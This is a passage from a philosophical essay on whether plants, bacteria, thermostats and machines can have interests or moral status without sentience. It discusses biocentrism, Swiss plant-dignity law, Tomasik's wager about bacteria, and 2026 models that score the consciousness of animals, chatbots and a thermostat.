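On this account, the ends of an organism such as a maple don't depend on what anyone wants from it. A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have hearts, so only pumping is the heart's function.

However, the same reasoning applies to things that are not alive. An engineer puts a strip of two metals into a thermostat because such strips bend as the temperature changes. The thermostat's parts exist because of what they do, and the device as a whole has an end, to regulate temperature. Corroded contacts frustrate that end. So if acid is bad for the maple, corrosion is bad for the thermostat itself, and not only for the people in the house.

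Taylor answered that a machine's goals are "derivative" and a living thing's are "original". Basl and Sandler consider two things he might have meant and object to both. The first is that machines have derivative goals because they exist only for people to use. But farmers also plant corn for people to use, and a drought would still be bad for the corn after the farmers had abandoned the field. The second is that nobody can explain a machine's goals without mentioning its designer's intentions. But parents may steer a child toward a certain career, and a promotion would still be good for the child.

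These examples support less than Basl and Sandler need. The child has a mind, which is enough to make the goal her own. The corn example shows that being useful to people does not cancel an interest that something already has, but it does not show that making a thing for a purpose gives it an interest. Basl argued in 2014 only that if organisms that feel nothing have interests because of their ends, then machines do too.

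### Ways to keep thermostats out

The American philosopher Gary Varner counted only functions that come from natural selection, which excludes thermostats. Holm tests this restriction with Arto, an imaginary cell that scientists assemble from non-living chemicals. Arto takes in energy, grows and can copy itself, and its membrane controls what enters and leaves. If the membrane fails, Arto dies, just as a yeast cell would. But Arto has no ancestors, so natural selection gave its membrane no function. On Varner's account, the failure therefore does not harm Arto, although it would harm the yeast cell. Varner accepted that his theory would leave out some possible organisms.

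The restriction may also let in too much. According to the philosopher Mark Bedau, whom Moosavi cites, even clay crystals can meet the conditions for natural selection, but hardly anyone thinks that they have interests.

Basl, in *Nothing Good Will Come from Giving up on Aetiological Accounts of Teleology*, deals with Arto by counting artificial selection as well as natural selection. Arto's designers gave it a membrane because membranes filter, so filtering is the membrane's function. On this account thermostats have interests too, which Basl accepts. Interests still depend on a thing's history, however. Basl imagines throwing parts over his shoulder while he searches a box of gears, and the parts landing by chance as a working clock. He says it would not really be a clock, because it would not have the purpose of telling time. By the same reasoning, a cell identical to Arto that formed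 by pure chance would have no interests.

Holm raises another problem with selection. Researchers have produced laboratory mice with a gene that causes cancer. Because people selected the gene for that effect, it is supposed to cause cancer, yet cancer is plainly bad for the mouse. Holm directs this objection at Varner, but it is more damaging to Basl, who explicitly counts artificial selection.

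Holm himself proposes basing interests on self-maintenance instead of history, so that something is in an organism's interest if it helps the organism keep itself in existence. Arto has interests on this account, and a biologist can learn what is good for it by observing how it works now. An ordinary thermostat has none, because it does nothing to maintain itself. But a candle flame and a hurricane do help maintain themselves. Holm could exclude the flame by requiring a system to produce distinct parts that each help sustain the whole, as a cell does. He prefers to accept that flames and hurricanes have interests, and leaves open whether those interests matter morally.

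The two approaches also disagree about what is good for an ordinary plant. A soybean plant yellows and dies as its seeds ripen, but it stays green longer if someone removes the young pods. If the plant's good depends on what natural selection favoured in its ancestors, removing the pods is bad for it, because it then leaves no offspring. If its good is to stay in existence, removing them is good for it. A biocentrist who wants to take the soybean's interests into account needs to know which approach is right.

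Moosavi thinks both approaches mistakenly try to derive what is good for something from purely causal facts. She uses another of Bedau's examples, a stick that drifts against a rock in a river and creates a backwash that pins it there. The stick stays in place because of something it does, but it does not benefit from being pinned.

She starts instead from a theory of functions that already includes value. On this theory, people who say that a part has a function assume that someone or something benefits when it works. Her argument goes as follows:

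1. Organisms are goal-directed, and their parts have functions.
2. A function presupposes a beneficiary with a good of its own.
3. At least some functions of an organism's parts do not depend on benefits to anything outside the organism.
4. The beneficiary of those functions must be the organism itself, which therefore has a good of its own.

This argument does not extend to artifacts. A car can carry people, make noise and pollute the air, but only carrying people is its function, because that is what people want from it. Similarly, a thermostat's switch has a function because people want a warm room. The switch benefits those people, so there is no reason to think that it also benefits the thermostat. A sheep bred for long wool is a mixed case, since its wool benefits the textile maker while its heart benefits the sheep itself.

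Moosavi gives a good explanation of why people treat the tree and the thermostat differently, but Singer does not have to accept that the tree has interests. He could agree that functions in her sense require a beneficiary and conclude that a tree's roots have no such functions, only effects that explain why trees have roots. Moosavi acknowledges that her argument depends on a disputed theory of functions and cannot establish on its own which things have interests.

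The table compares the accounts, on the assumption that none of the four things feels anything.

| What having interests requires | Maple | Arto | Thermostat | Hurricane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentience (Singer) | No interests | No interests | No interests | No interests |
| Ends from natural selection (Varner) | Interests | No interests | No interests | No interests |
| Ends from natural or artificial selection (Basl) | Interests | Interests | Interests | No interests |
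| Self-maintenance (Holm) | Interests | Interests | No interests | Interests |
| Being the beneficiary of functions (Moosavi) | Interests | Interests | No interests | No interests |

### Interests that may not count

The link between trees and thermostats can support opposite conclusions. Basl grants that trees have interests and concludes that thermostats have them too. Feinberg and others find it absurd that a thermostat could have interests, and conclude that the argument from function must also fail for trees. The absurdity is a reason to reject some step of the argument, but it does not show which one. The idea may also seem absurd partly because people assume that, if thermostats had interests, anyone who replaced one would owe it some consideration.

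That thought also requires the premise that interests of this kind count morally. In 1992 the British philosopher John O'Neill pointed out that a person can know what is good for something without having any reason to promote it. A doctor knows what is good for the malaria parasite, a single-celled organism, and uses that knowledge to kill it. A biocentrist can say that the parasite's interests count but that the patient's outweigh them. Yet a doctor who gave no thought to the parasite's interests would not seem to have overlooked anything.

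Taylor accepted that having a good of one's own is not enough for moral status. He argued separately that people who see humans as one species among many in a web of life, with no natural superiority, will come to respect every organism. A critic can accept the biology in this view without coming to respect every organism.

In his 2014 paper, Basl argues that when a machine's interests conflict with what people legitimately want, the people's wishes always take priority. His first example is someone who doesn't want children and chooses to be sterilized. The operation stops healthy organs from doing what they evolved to do, but it is permissible because the person wants it. The example is weak evidence about trees or machines, because the interests on both sides belong to one person, who may also choose to give up her own pleasure or comfort.

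In Basl's other case, biologists could learn something about the origins of plant life by growing a million trees and then destroying them, with no harmful side effects. Basl thinks this would be morally permissible. If he is right, even a million interests of this kind count for less than human curiosity. He admits that the example will not persuade someone who thinks trees matter more than that.

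In a 2019 book that Moosavi discusses, Basl goes further and holds that interests based only on function generally have no moral weight, and that biocentrism is therefore false. He imagines the last woman on Earth deciding whether to destroy her remaining machines before she dies, and thinks she has no duty to spare them. Moosavi replies that she could equally lack this duty because the machines have no interests at all.

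Basl modelled the case on an older one, in which the last man on Earth considers wiping out all remaining non-sentient life. Many people think this would be wrong, and biocentrists can point out that people react differently to Basl's case. But in the older case, people may be reacting to the loss of beauty or of whole species, rather than to the interests of each tree.

### Could desires be enough?

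A being might also matter because of what it wants. If satisfying desires is good in itself, and a system can have desires without experience, then a system that feels nothing could still have a moral claim on others. The American philosopher Shelly Kagan argued in 2019 that agency, the capacity to have preferences and act on them, can be enough for moral standing even without sentience.

How widely this view applies depends on what counts as a preference. On a liberal account, a system prefers one outcome to another if it reliably acts to bring about the first instead of the second. By that standard, dodder, a vine that grows toward tomato when it could grow toward wheat, prefers tomato, and a thermostat set to 20 degrees prefers 20 to 18.

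If preferences in this sense counted morally, then, oddly, turning a thermostat's dial could help it. Suppose a room is at 18 degrees and the dial is at 20. Someone could satisfy the thermostat's preference by heating the room or, more easily, by turning the dial down to 18. A factory could even improve the world by making millions of thermostats and setting each to the temperature of the warehouse. Giving each satisfied preference only a tiny value would do little to avoid this problem, because enough of them would still outweigh the relief of a person's headache.

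Changing a person's desires is different from changing a thermostat's set point. Guards who drugged a prisoner until she no longer wanted to leave would not have given her what she wanted. Her wish to leave is connected to her plans and to the people she misses, and she would have objected to losing it. The thermostat has no other aims that depend on its set point, so it loses nothing when the set point changes.

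Plants are more like the prisoner in one respect, because their ends depend on one another. A treatment that stopped a seedling from growing toward light would also stop it from making enough sugar to grow roots and set seed. The treatment is therefore plausibly bad for the seedling, but this does not show that the seedling wants light.

Basl thinks the capacity for attitudes, such as liking or minding something, is what matters morally. He imagines a being that sees colours but has no emotional response to them, and argues that nobody would wrong it by showing it a red square and then leaving it in darkness. He says the same of a being that has the sensations people call painful but cannot dislike them. On this view, experience without attitudes creates no interests. The examples do not show whether a being could have such attitudes without any experience.

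A stricter account of desire would require a system to represent an outcome that does not yet exist, choose among ways of reaching it, and weigh it against other aims. The system should also stop pursuing the outcome when it is no longer worth having. A rat can do much of this when it learns to press a lever for food and stops after the food has made it ill. An ordinary thermostat cannot, and nobody has shown that plants can.

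The stricter account excludes these simple regulators, but it does not exclude every machine that feels nothing. Dennett's imaginary thermostat, which recognises shivering visitors and shops around for fuel, meets part of it. Whether such a machine's desires would matter morally depends on whether desires must be conscious to matter.

### Kammerer's ethics without sentience

In 2022 the French philosopher François Kammerer argued that ethics should probably stop relying on sentience. He assumes materialism, the view that the mind is entirely physical. People give experience a special place in ethics largely because of how it seems when they introspect. Pain seems to have a quality unlike anything else in the physical world, and that quality seems to be what makes it bad. If materialism is true, pain is one physical process among many, and the impression that it is radically different is misleading.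 Kammerer concludes that consciousness is probably not especially important morally.

An ethics based on desires could still condemn torture as harmful, even if it defined desires without reference to experience. A person in agony desperately wants it to stop and cannot pursue anything else she cares about.

One can object that introspection might mislead people about the nature of pain but not about whether pain is bad, just as people were wrong for centuries about what fire is but right that it burns. Kammerer can answer that people judge pain to be bad in a special way because of the same appearance that misleads them, so a materialist needs some other reason to trust the judgement. But many people are more confident that agony is bad because of how it feels than that materialism is true, and they could reasonably give up materialism rather than the judgement.

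Even if Kammerer is right, plants do not automatically gain moral status, because they would still need the kind of desires that matter morally. His view does make the definition of desire more important. Someone who relies on sentience can exclude the thermostat because it feels nothing, but Kammerer needs another reason to exclude it.

### The dignity of plants in Switzerland

Swiss law requires officials to deal with some of these questions. A 1992 referendum added to the constitution a duty to take account of the "dignity of living beings", and a law on gene technology that took effect in 2004 applies that duty to animals and plants. Nobody had established what this meant for plants. The job of working it out went to the Federal Ethics Committee on Non-Human Biotechnology (ECNH), an advisory body of twelve members, at least half of them ethicists.

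ECNH's *The dignity of living beings with regard to plants* appeared in April 2008. It describes the size of each majority in words and gives no vote counts.

| Question | Committee's answer |
|---|---|
| Do organisms count for their own sake because they are alive? | Yes, by a clear majority; small minorities required sentience or reason |
| Can something be harmed without consciously experiencing it? | Yes, by a clear majority |
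| Do individual plants have worth of their own? | Yes, by a clear majority |
| Do plant communities, such as forests, have it? | No, by a clear majority |
| Do species count for their own sake? | No, by a slight majority |
| Is it wrong to harm plants arbitrarily? | Yes, unanimously |
| Does treating plants purely as tools require moral justification? | Yes, by a majority |
| Can anyone own plants without moral limits? | No, by a majority |
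| Does genetic modification conflict with a plant's dignity? | No, by a majority, if the plant can still reproduce and adapt |
| Do people need weaker reasons to use plants than to use vertebrates? | Yes, by a majority |

The members all agreed that harming plants arbitrarily is wrong, but for different reasons. Their example was a farmer who mows grass for his animals and then, on the way home, cuts the heads off flowers with his scythe for no reason. Most members thought this was wrong because he does something bad to the flowers. A minority thought it was wrong because it expresses a bad attitude, which is similar to Kant's view of cruelty to animals. Their agreement therefore doesn't mean that every member thought flowers matter for their own sake.

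The committee defined a being with a good of its own as one that can be injured, but did not explain how injuring a plant differs from damaging a machine. Its definition therefore leaves open whether a thermostat has a good of its own. Members who think organisms matter morally simply because they are alive can exclude the thermostat, but they still have to explain why being alive makes the moral difference.

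The Swiss committee's conclusions allow people to do almost anything to a plant if they have a reason. A majority thought that any action serving human self-preservation is justified if it is appropriate and cautious. At the press conference, one member suggested that even the pleasure of picking petals off a daisy might be reason enough, according to AFP's *Plants deserve respect, Swiss committee says* (2008).

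ECNH's *Report of activities 2008–2011* describes the reaction. Some plant scientists objected to the committee considering the question at all. In October 2008 the committee and the Swiss people received an Ig Nobel Prize, a satirical award for work that makes people laugh, then think. In June 2009, about 40 people from universities and politics discussed the conclusions at a workshop in Bern. The committee later returned to the dignity of living beings in ECNH's *New Plant Breeding Techniques*.

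In the activities report, ECNH summarized its 2008 conclusions, writing that it had found no case in which weighing a plant's interests would forbid harming it, except where the harm was arbitrary. It concluded that for plants, the dignity of living beings is "essentially a moral appeal" to remember that they are alive.

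## How should we treat systems whose consciousness is uncertain?

Someone who wipes a kitchen counter with bleach kills millions of bacteria. If bacteria feel nothing, and only beings that feel count morally, their deaths do not matter. But nobody can be certain that bacteria feel nothing, and they are so numerous that even a very small chance that they feel something might matter a great deal.

### Tomasik's wager

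On his website, Reducing Suffering, the writer Brian Tomasik estimates how much beings that may be sentient count morally, starting with insects. He gives a 40 per cent chance that insects are sentient and, if they are, a 50 per cent chance that he would count each one at least a tenth as much as a human. Multiplying 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1 gives each insect an expected weight of 0.02 of a human. The world's roughly 10¹⁸ insects would then count as much as 2 × 10¹⁶ humans, although only about 10¹⁰ humans exist.

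He is far more sceptical about bacteria, but he doesn't think he could reasonably put their chance of being sentient below 10⁻⁸, or one in a hundred million. He puts the chance that he would then weigh them roughly like large animals at no less than one in a hundred. To be very conservative, he sets the total discount at 10⁻¹². One estimate puts the number of bacteria on Earth at 5 × 10³⁰, so

5 × 10³⁰ × 10⁻¹² = 5 × 10¹⁸

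On these figures, bacteria outweigh humans by 500 million to one. Humans would outweigh bacteria only if the discount were smaller than about 2 × 10⁻²¹, and it is hard to see what evidence could justify that much confidence. The reasoning resembles Blaise Pascal's argument that even a small chance of an infinite reward makes it rational to believe in God.

Someone who accepted the wager would still not know how to act on it. Tomasik points out that deodorant kills bacteria that feed on sweat, but if the sweat washes down the drain, other bacteria will eat it and then die too. He suggests cremation, because a burned body feeds no bacteria. Cremation helps only if a bacterium's life contains more bad than good, and nobody has evidence about this. The wager may also extend to the cells of the human body, which, like bacteria, can be damaged and stressed.

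### Human units and bacterium units

Tomasik came to distrust this argument because it averages over different opinions about how much a bacterium is worth, and the average depends on the unit. To take a simple case, suppose a bacterium is worth either as much as a human or a thousandth as much, with even odds. In human units, its average value is

(1 + 0.001) ÷ 2 ≈ 0.5

If the bacterium is the unit instead, a human is worth either 1 bacterium or 1,000, which averages 500.5. A bacterium is then worth 1 ÷ 500.5, or about 0.002 of a human. The opinions and the odds are the same in both calculations, but one makes bacteria 250 times as important as the other does.

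In *Two envelopes problem for brain size and moral uncertainty* (Reducing Suffering), Tomasik considers a choice between sparing one human or two elephants from pain. He assumes, from an old estimate, that an elephant has a quarter as many neurons as a human. If every animal counts equally, helping the elephants does twice as much good as helping the human. If value depends on the number of neurons, it does half as much. If both views are equally likely, helping the elephants does 1.25 times as much good on average, so it seems the better choice. But measured against helping the elephants, helping the human also does either half or twice as much good, which again averages 1.25, so whichever choice a person starts with, the other looks better. The problem is named after a puzzle in which one envelope contains twice as much money as another, and a similar calculation implies that people should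 keep swapping them.

This contradiction arises when people are unsure which scale of value to use, but not when they are unsure where an animal falls on a single scale. Suppose that value depended only on how fast neurons fire in certain pleasure centres, and that biologists had measured this in humans but not in elephants. They could safely average over the possible results for elephants, because all of them would be on the same scale. "Count every animal equally" and "count neurons", however, are different moral theories, and neither specifies how to convert its values into the other's. Multiplying every value in one theory by 1,000 doesn't change how that theory ranks the options, but it can reverse the ranking produced by averaging the two theories.

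Tomasik therefore prefers to imagine a parliament in which each theory has a faction. The factions bargain and divide the resources, so none wins everything just by naming larger numbers.

This objection applies to only part of the wager. The discount of 10⁻¹² combines the chance that bacteria are sentient with the chance of giving them a high weight, and the problem of units affects the second. Tomasik accepts that the wager can work if sentience is all-or-nothing. Anyone who thinks there is a fact about whether bacteria feel, and that their feelings would matter as much as a human's, still has to multiply the number of bacteria, 5 × 10³⁰, by some small probability.

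Tomasik no longer thinks there is a fact about whether a system such as a bacterium is sentient. In a note added in 2016 to the essay on Reducing Suffering, he calls his earlier talk of a "probability of sentience" confused and says that many disagreements about consciousness are mostly ethical. In his view, once people know everything a bacterium does, there is no hidden feeling left to discover, and they can only decide how much they care about it. This avoids the wager, but it depends on a view of consciousness that Chalmers and many others reject.

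### A little weight for everything

Tomasik proposes a graded scale instead of a wager, with concern for a system falling as it gets simpler but never reaching zero. He gives plants a very small weight and bacteria a much smaller one. He would let vast numbers of bacteria die to save one mouse, or even one mosquito.

Tiny weights alone do not stop bacteria from dominating the total. If each bacterium had a weight of 10⁻¹², their total weight would again be 5 × 10¹⁸, this time without any probabilities. The scale has to drop very steeply to prevent this, and Tomasik acknowledges that choosing its shape is hard. He says he cares less about an insect-sized mass of bacteria than about an insect, although each bacterium is itself an agent. He suggests that importance might grow faster than size between bacteria and insects, and more slowly than size above that, but he calls this "a subtle and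 non-obvious stance".

In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Brian Tomasik, October 6, 2016*, Tomasik holds that machines can also have some degree of consciousness. He thinks various abilities add to it, including reinforcement learning, in which a system changes its behaviour to obtain more reward. On this view, even a simple program that learns this way carries slight moral weight, and so does a thermostat, though presumably less. Tomasik thinks that a single electron would never matter in practice, but that the roughly 10⁸⁰ electrons in the universe might matter together.

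Tomasik reasons that "consciousness" is a concept with typical examples, such as a waking human, and that everything resembles those examples to some degree. Muehlhauser agrees that consciousness has no sharp boundary but objects that using concepts this way would make everything a little bit of everything. On that view, an electron would be slightly a piece of furniture, and an admirer of modern Ukrainian architecture would have to feel some affection for sea slugs. Tomasik replies that such distant cases matter to someone who wants to maximise something. If a person wanted as many tables as possible and had to choose between one table and an unimaginably large number of electrons, it would be less clear that the electrons should count for nothing.

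Muehlhauser has the stronger argument because, as Godfrey-Smith argued, even if experience comes in degrees, it doesn't follow that simpler systems have any. But Tomasik is describing what he cares about, and facts about concepts can't show that he is wrong to care about electrons. They also agree that their practical advice might be similar if Tomasik treated the smallest moral weights as zero.

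### Realistic candidates and non-negligible chances

Another approach is to decide which systems deserve consideration before asking how much they count. Birch (2024), in *The Edge of Sentience*, calls a system a "sentience candidate" if the evidence implies a realistic possibility of sentience that it would be irresponsible to ignore, and is rich enough for people to identify risks to the system's welfare and design precautions. An "investigation priority" falls short of this standard, but more research could plausibly make it a candidate, and human activity affects it in ways that might then call for precautions. Birch (2025), in *Précis of The Edge of Sentience*, recommends asking which of these categories, if either, a system belongs to, instead of asking whether it is sentient.

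Birch's candidates for sentience include all adult vertebrates, octopuses, crabs and adult insects. Spiders, snails and nematode worms such as *C. elegans* are investigation priorities. Candidates do not automatically receive any particular protection. Birch wants informed and inclusive bodies, such as citizens' assemblies, to judge which precautions would be proportionate to the risk. According to SelfAwarePatterns' *The edge of sentience in animals* (2024), a blog review of his book, he puts plants and single-celled organisms in neither category because he finds no credible evidence that they are sentient. By the same standard, a thermostat belongs in neither, since nothing known about it suggests that it can feel or be harmed.

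In *The Moral Circle* (2025), the American philosopher Jeff Sebo defends the more inclusive rule that a being deserves some moral consideration if there is a non-negligible chance that it matters. Whether plants, microbes and machines qualify depends on what counts as negligible and on how people estimate the chance that they matter.

If the cut-off is one in a thousand, Tomasik's figure of 10⁻⁸ for bacteria is far below it, so bacteria would get no consideration and the wager could not begin. But someone who estimates the chance from theories instead, and gives just 1 per cent credence to biopsychism, must put the chance that a bacterium feels something at 1 per cent at least, which is ten times the cut-off. If she also gives 1 per cent to Chalmers's suggestion that thermostats have experiences, thermostats pass the cut-off too. However, a thermostat that could not feel anything good or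 bad might have no welfare to consider.

| Rule | Plants | Microbes | Thermostats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birch's test | Neither candidate nor priority | Neither candidate nor priority | Neither, by the same standard |
| Cut-off of 1 in 1,000, using Tomasik's estimate for bacteria | He gives no figure, but thinks them likelier than bacteria | Excluded | He gives no figure |
| Cut-off of 1 in 1,000, with 1 per cent credence in theories on which the system matters | Included | Included | Included |
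| Tomasik's graded weights | Very small weight | Much smaller weight | Some weight, like everything else |

The objection that low thresholds include everything is therefore a serious one for Sebo's rule. Respectable theories disagree so widely that almost any system matters according to at least one of them, and anyone who gives some credence to the view that a system can have interests without sentience will include still more. Sebo's defenders can reply that the consideration owed may be very small, so a gardener could consider a weed for a moment and pull it up anyway. But then the rule does little to guide her, because she still has to decide how much each system counts, which was the difficulty with Tomasik's scale.

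Birch's test has the opposite difficulty. In a commentary on the book, Farhan Lakhany points out that Birch accepts biopsychism as a view on which reasonable people may disagree. Yet the test excludes plants and microbes by requiring evidence that biopsychists consider irrelevant, since they think being alive is enough for consciousness. Without that requirement, all living things would be candidates and the test would give no guidance. But by keeping it, Birch takes a side in the dispute over consciousness, which he had hoped to avoid.

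Birch's second condition partly answers the question. Even a convinced biopsychist cannot say whether a bacterium would prefer cold to heat, or would be better off never having existed, so no committee could design precautions for it. That is a practical reason to leave bacteria out of policy, whichever theory is true. This reason is weaker for plants, because people know a good deal about what damages them. To exclude plants, Birch has to rely on the lack of evidence that the damage feels like anything, and here Lakhany is right that the test is not neutral.

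### Some status for plants, but less than for pigs

Terrill and Veit (2024), in *Better to be a Pig Dissatisfied than a Plant Satisfied*, suspect that many critics reject plant sentience because they fear what would follow. If plants felt anything, the worry goes, eating a carrot would be as bad as eating a pig. Terrill and Veit argue that this does not follow, from three assumptions:

1. Sentience comes in degrees.
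2. Plants may have a rudimentary form of it, which they call quasi-sentience.
3. Moral status also comes in degrees, and depends on the degree of sentience.

Plants may then have partial moral status. Terrill and Veit, citing earlier work by Sebo and Jason Schukraft on insects, say that a non-negligible chance of quasi-sentience creates some obligation to take plants into account. They mention a 2020 survey in which about 7 per cent of philosophers accepted or leaned toward the view that some plants are conscious. Someone who gave that minority even a one-in-ten chance of being right would put the probability of plant consciousness well above a cut-off of one in a thousand.

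In practice, they ask for modest changes. They still prefer eating plants to eating animals, and they want people to reconsider deforestation and farming methods. They suggest giving plants such a low value that an animal's interests outweigh those of many plants, though they allow that a whole forest might outweigh one pig.

The argument shows that a person can grant plants some moral status without treating them as the equals of animals, but it gives less support to the idea that plants have any such status. "Quasi-sentience" sometimes means a state with only some features of sentience, and sometimes means feelings too faint for humans to imagine. A claim that plants have faint feelings needs the same kind of evidence as a claim that they have strong ones, and experiments on plants have not produced it.

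The low value given to plants also needs a justification besides its convenient result. If a grass plant counted a millionth as much as a pig, a meadow of ten million grass plants would count as much as ten pigs. Terrill and Veit could choose a smaller fraction, but they would be choosing it to keep animals first, since no one has measured how much a plant feels.

### Scoring systems across theories

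Two projects published in 2026 try to replace rough guesses with a calculation that draws on many theories. Shiller, Duffy and colleagues (2026), in *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model*, start from 206 indicators, such as whether a system represents itself or has consistent preferences. Experts estimate how likely a system is to have each one. The indicators count for or against 20 broader features, such as attention and intelligence. How strongly each feature counts as evidence of consciousness depends on the "stance". The model uses 13 stances, which include both scientific theories and looser outlooks.

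The team gave every system the same starting probability of one in six and averaged the stances, giving more weight to those that experts found plausible. The median results were 0.85 for humans, 0.49 for chickens, 0.08 for the leading chatbots of 2024 and 0.006 for ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. Humans score below 1 partly because the calculation leaves out what people know from their own experience.

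Shiller and colleagues warn against reading the chicken's score as a 49 per cent chance that chickens are conscious, because the result depends heavily on the starting probability. They calculate that the evidence multiplies the odds for chickens by about 4.6. Starting from one in six, or odds of 0.2, this gives odds of 0.92 and a probability of about 48 per cent. Starting from one in a hundred gives about 4 per cent, and starting from one in two gives 82 per cent. The team has more confidence in comparisons, such as the ranking of chickens above chatbots, because the order stayed the same whatever the starting probability.

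The result also depends on which stances are included. Panpsychism and unlimited associative learning are not among the thirteen. Suppose that a plant's probability of being conscious were 0.01 under each of the thirteen, and that the team added a fourteenth, with equal weight, on which every living thing is conscious. The plant's average would rise from 0.01 to about 0.08, the same as the chatbots' score, though the team would have learned nothing new about plants.

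Shiller and colleagues acknowledge that how experts apply some indicators also depends on the theory they hold. One such indicator is whether a system consistently prefers or avoids certain activities or states. Whether dodder meets it depends on whether the expert thinks preferences require a mind.

### How a thermostat scores zero

The other project does include a thermostat. Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues (2026), in *From cacophony to hierarchy*, sort theories by the level at which they think consciousness depends on a system's organisation. The five levels are its outward behaviour, its computations, its physical causal structure, its self-maintenance as an organism, and its interaction with its surroundings. Each level has its own indicators, 37 in all. The calculation estimates the probability that a system has the right organisation at each level, then averages the five according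 to how likely each level is to be the one that matters:

overall score = w₁P₁ + w₂P₂ + w₃P₃ + w₄P₄ + w₅P₅

Each P is the probability for one level, and each w is that level's weight. The weights add up to 1, and in the main examples each is 0.2.

Chandaria and colleagues grant the thermostat two indicators, with what they call considerable charity. It scales its responses to the situation and regulates a quantity. They count the other 35 as absent, and the overall score is 0.000. Changing the weights makes no difference because every level scores practically zero.

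The weights make a large difference in less clear cases. With indicators that the team invented to illustrate the method, a fly scores 0.913, while a current language model scores 0.397 if an optimist judges its indicators and 0.005 if a sceptic does. The optimist's score rises to 0.793 if the first two levels get 40 per cent of the weight each, and falls to 0.099 if the last two do.

The thermostat's score of 0.000 is rounded, so it means less than 0.0005, not that experience is impossible. Chandaria and colleagues use the thermostat to check the method because they expect any sensible method to give it a very low score, so the result isn't independent evidence about thermostats. A panpsychist could say the method has failed the check.

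The score is so low partly because the calculation treats the indicators at each level as separate evidence. In a simplified version, an assessor starts with even odds and halves them for each missing indicator. After 35 missing indicators, the odds are about 1 in 34 billion. But if the thermostat lacks all 35 for one reason, perhaps that it has no brain, it might be fairer to halve the odds once, which leaves a probability of one in three. Some of the indicators clearly overlap. The second and third levels use the same seven headings, including a model of the world and a model of oneself, so a system that lacks either model can lose points for it twice. Shiller and colleagues recognise the same risk in their own model, and compare it to buying a second copy of a newspaper to check a story in the first.

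The framework allows an indicator to be treated as inapplicable instead of absent, in which case it does not affect the assessment. This would make a large difference for a plant. A plant cannot pass a conversation test, but neither can a dog, and failing is weak evidence about whether either feels anything.

A bacterium would be a harder test than a thermostat. The fly meets all six indicators at the organism level, which include a precarious existence, regulation of its internal state, a body it acts through, and good or bad feeling. Chandaria and colleagues credit the fly with good or bad feeling because it approaches some things and avoids others. *E. coli* does that too. An assessor who applied the same standard could credit it with all six indicators and score it close to 1 at that level. If the levels were weighted equally, its overall score would then be at least about 0.2. An assessor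 who thought approach and avoidance were not evidence of feeling would give it a far lower score.

Tomasik's lowest reasonable estimate for a bacterium was 10⁻⁸, which is 20 million times smaller than 0.2. The difference comes almost entirely from how each method treats behaviour that biologists understand well. Multiplying either figure by 5 × 10³⁰ would produce an enormous moral claim that depends on a choice about indicators.
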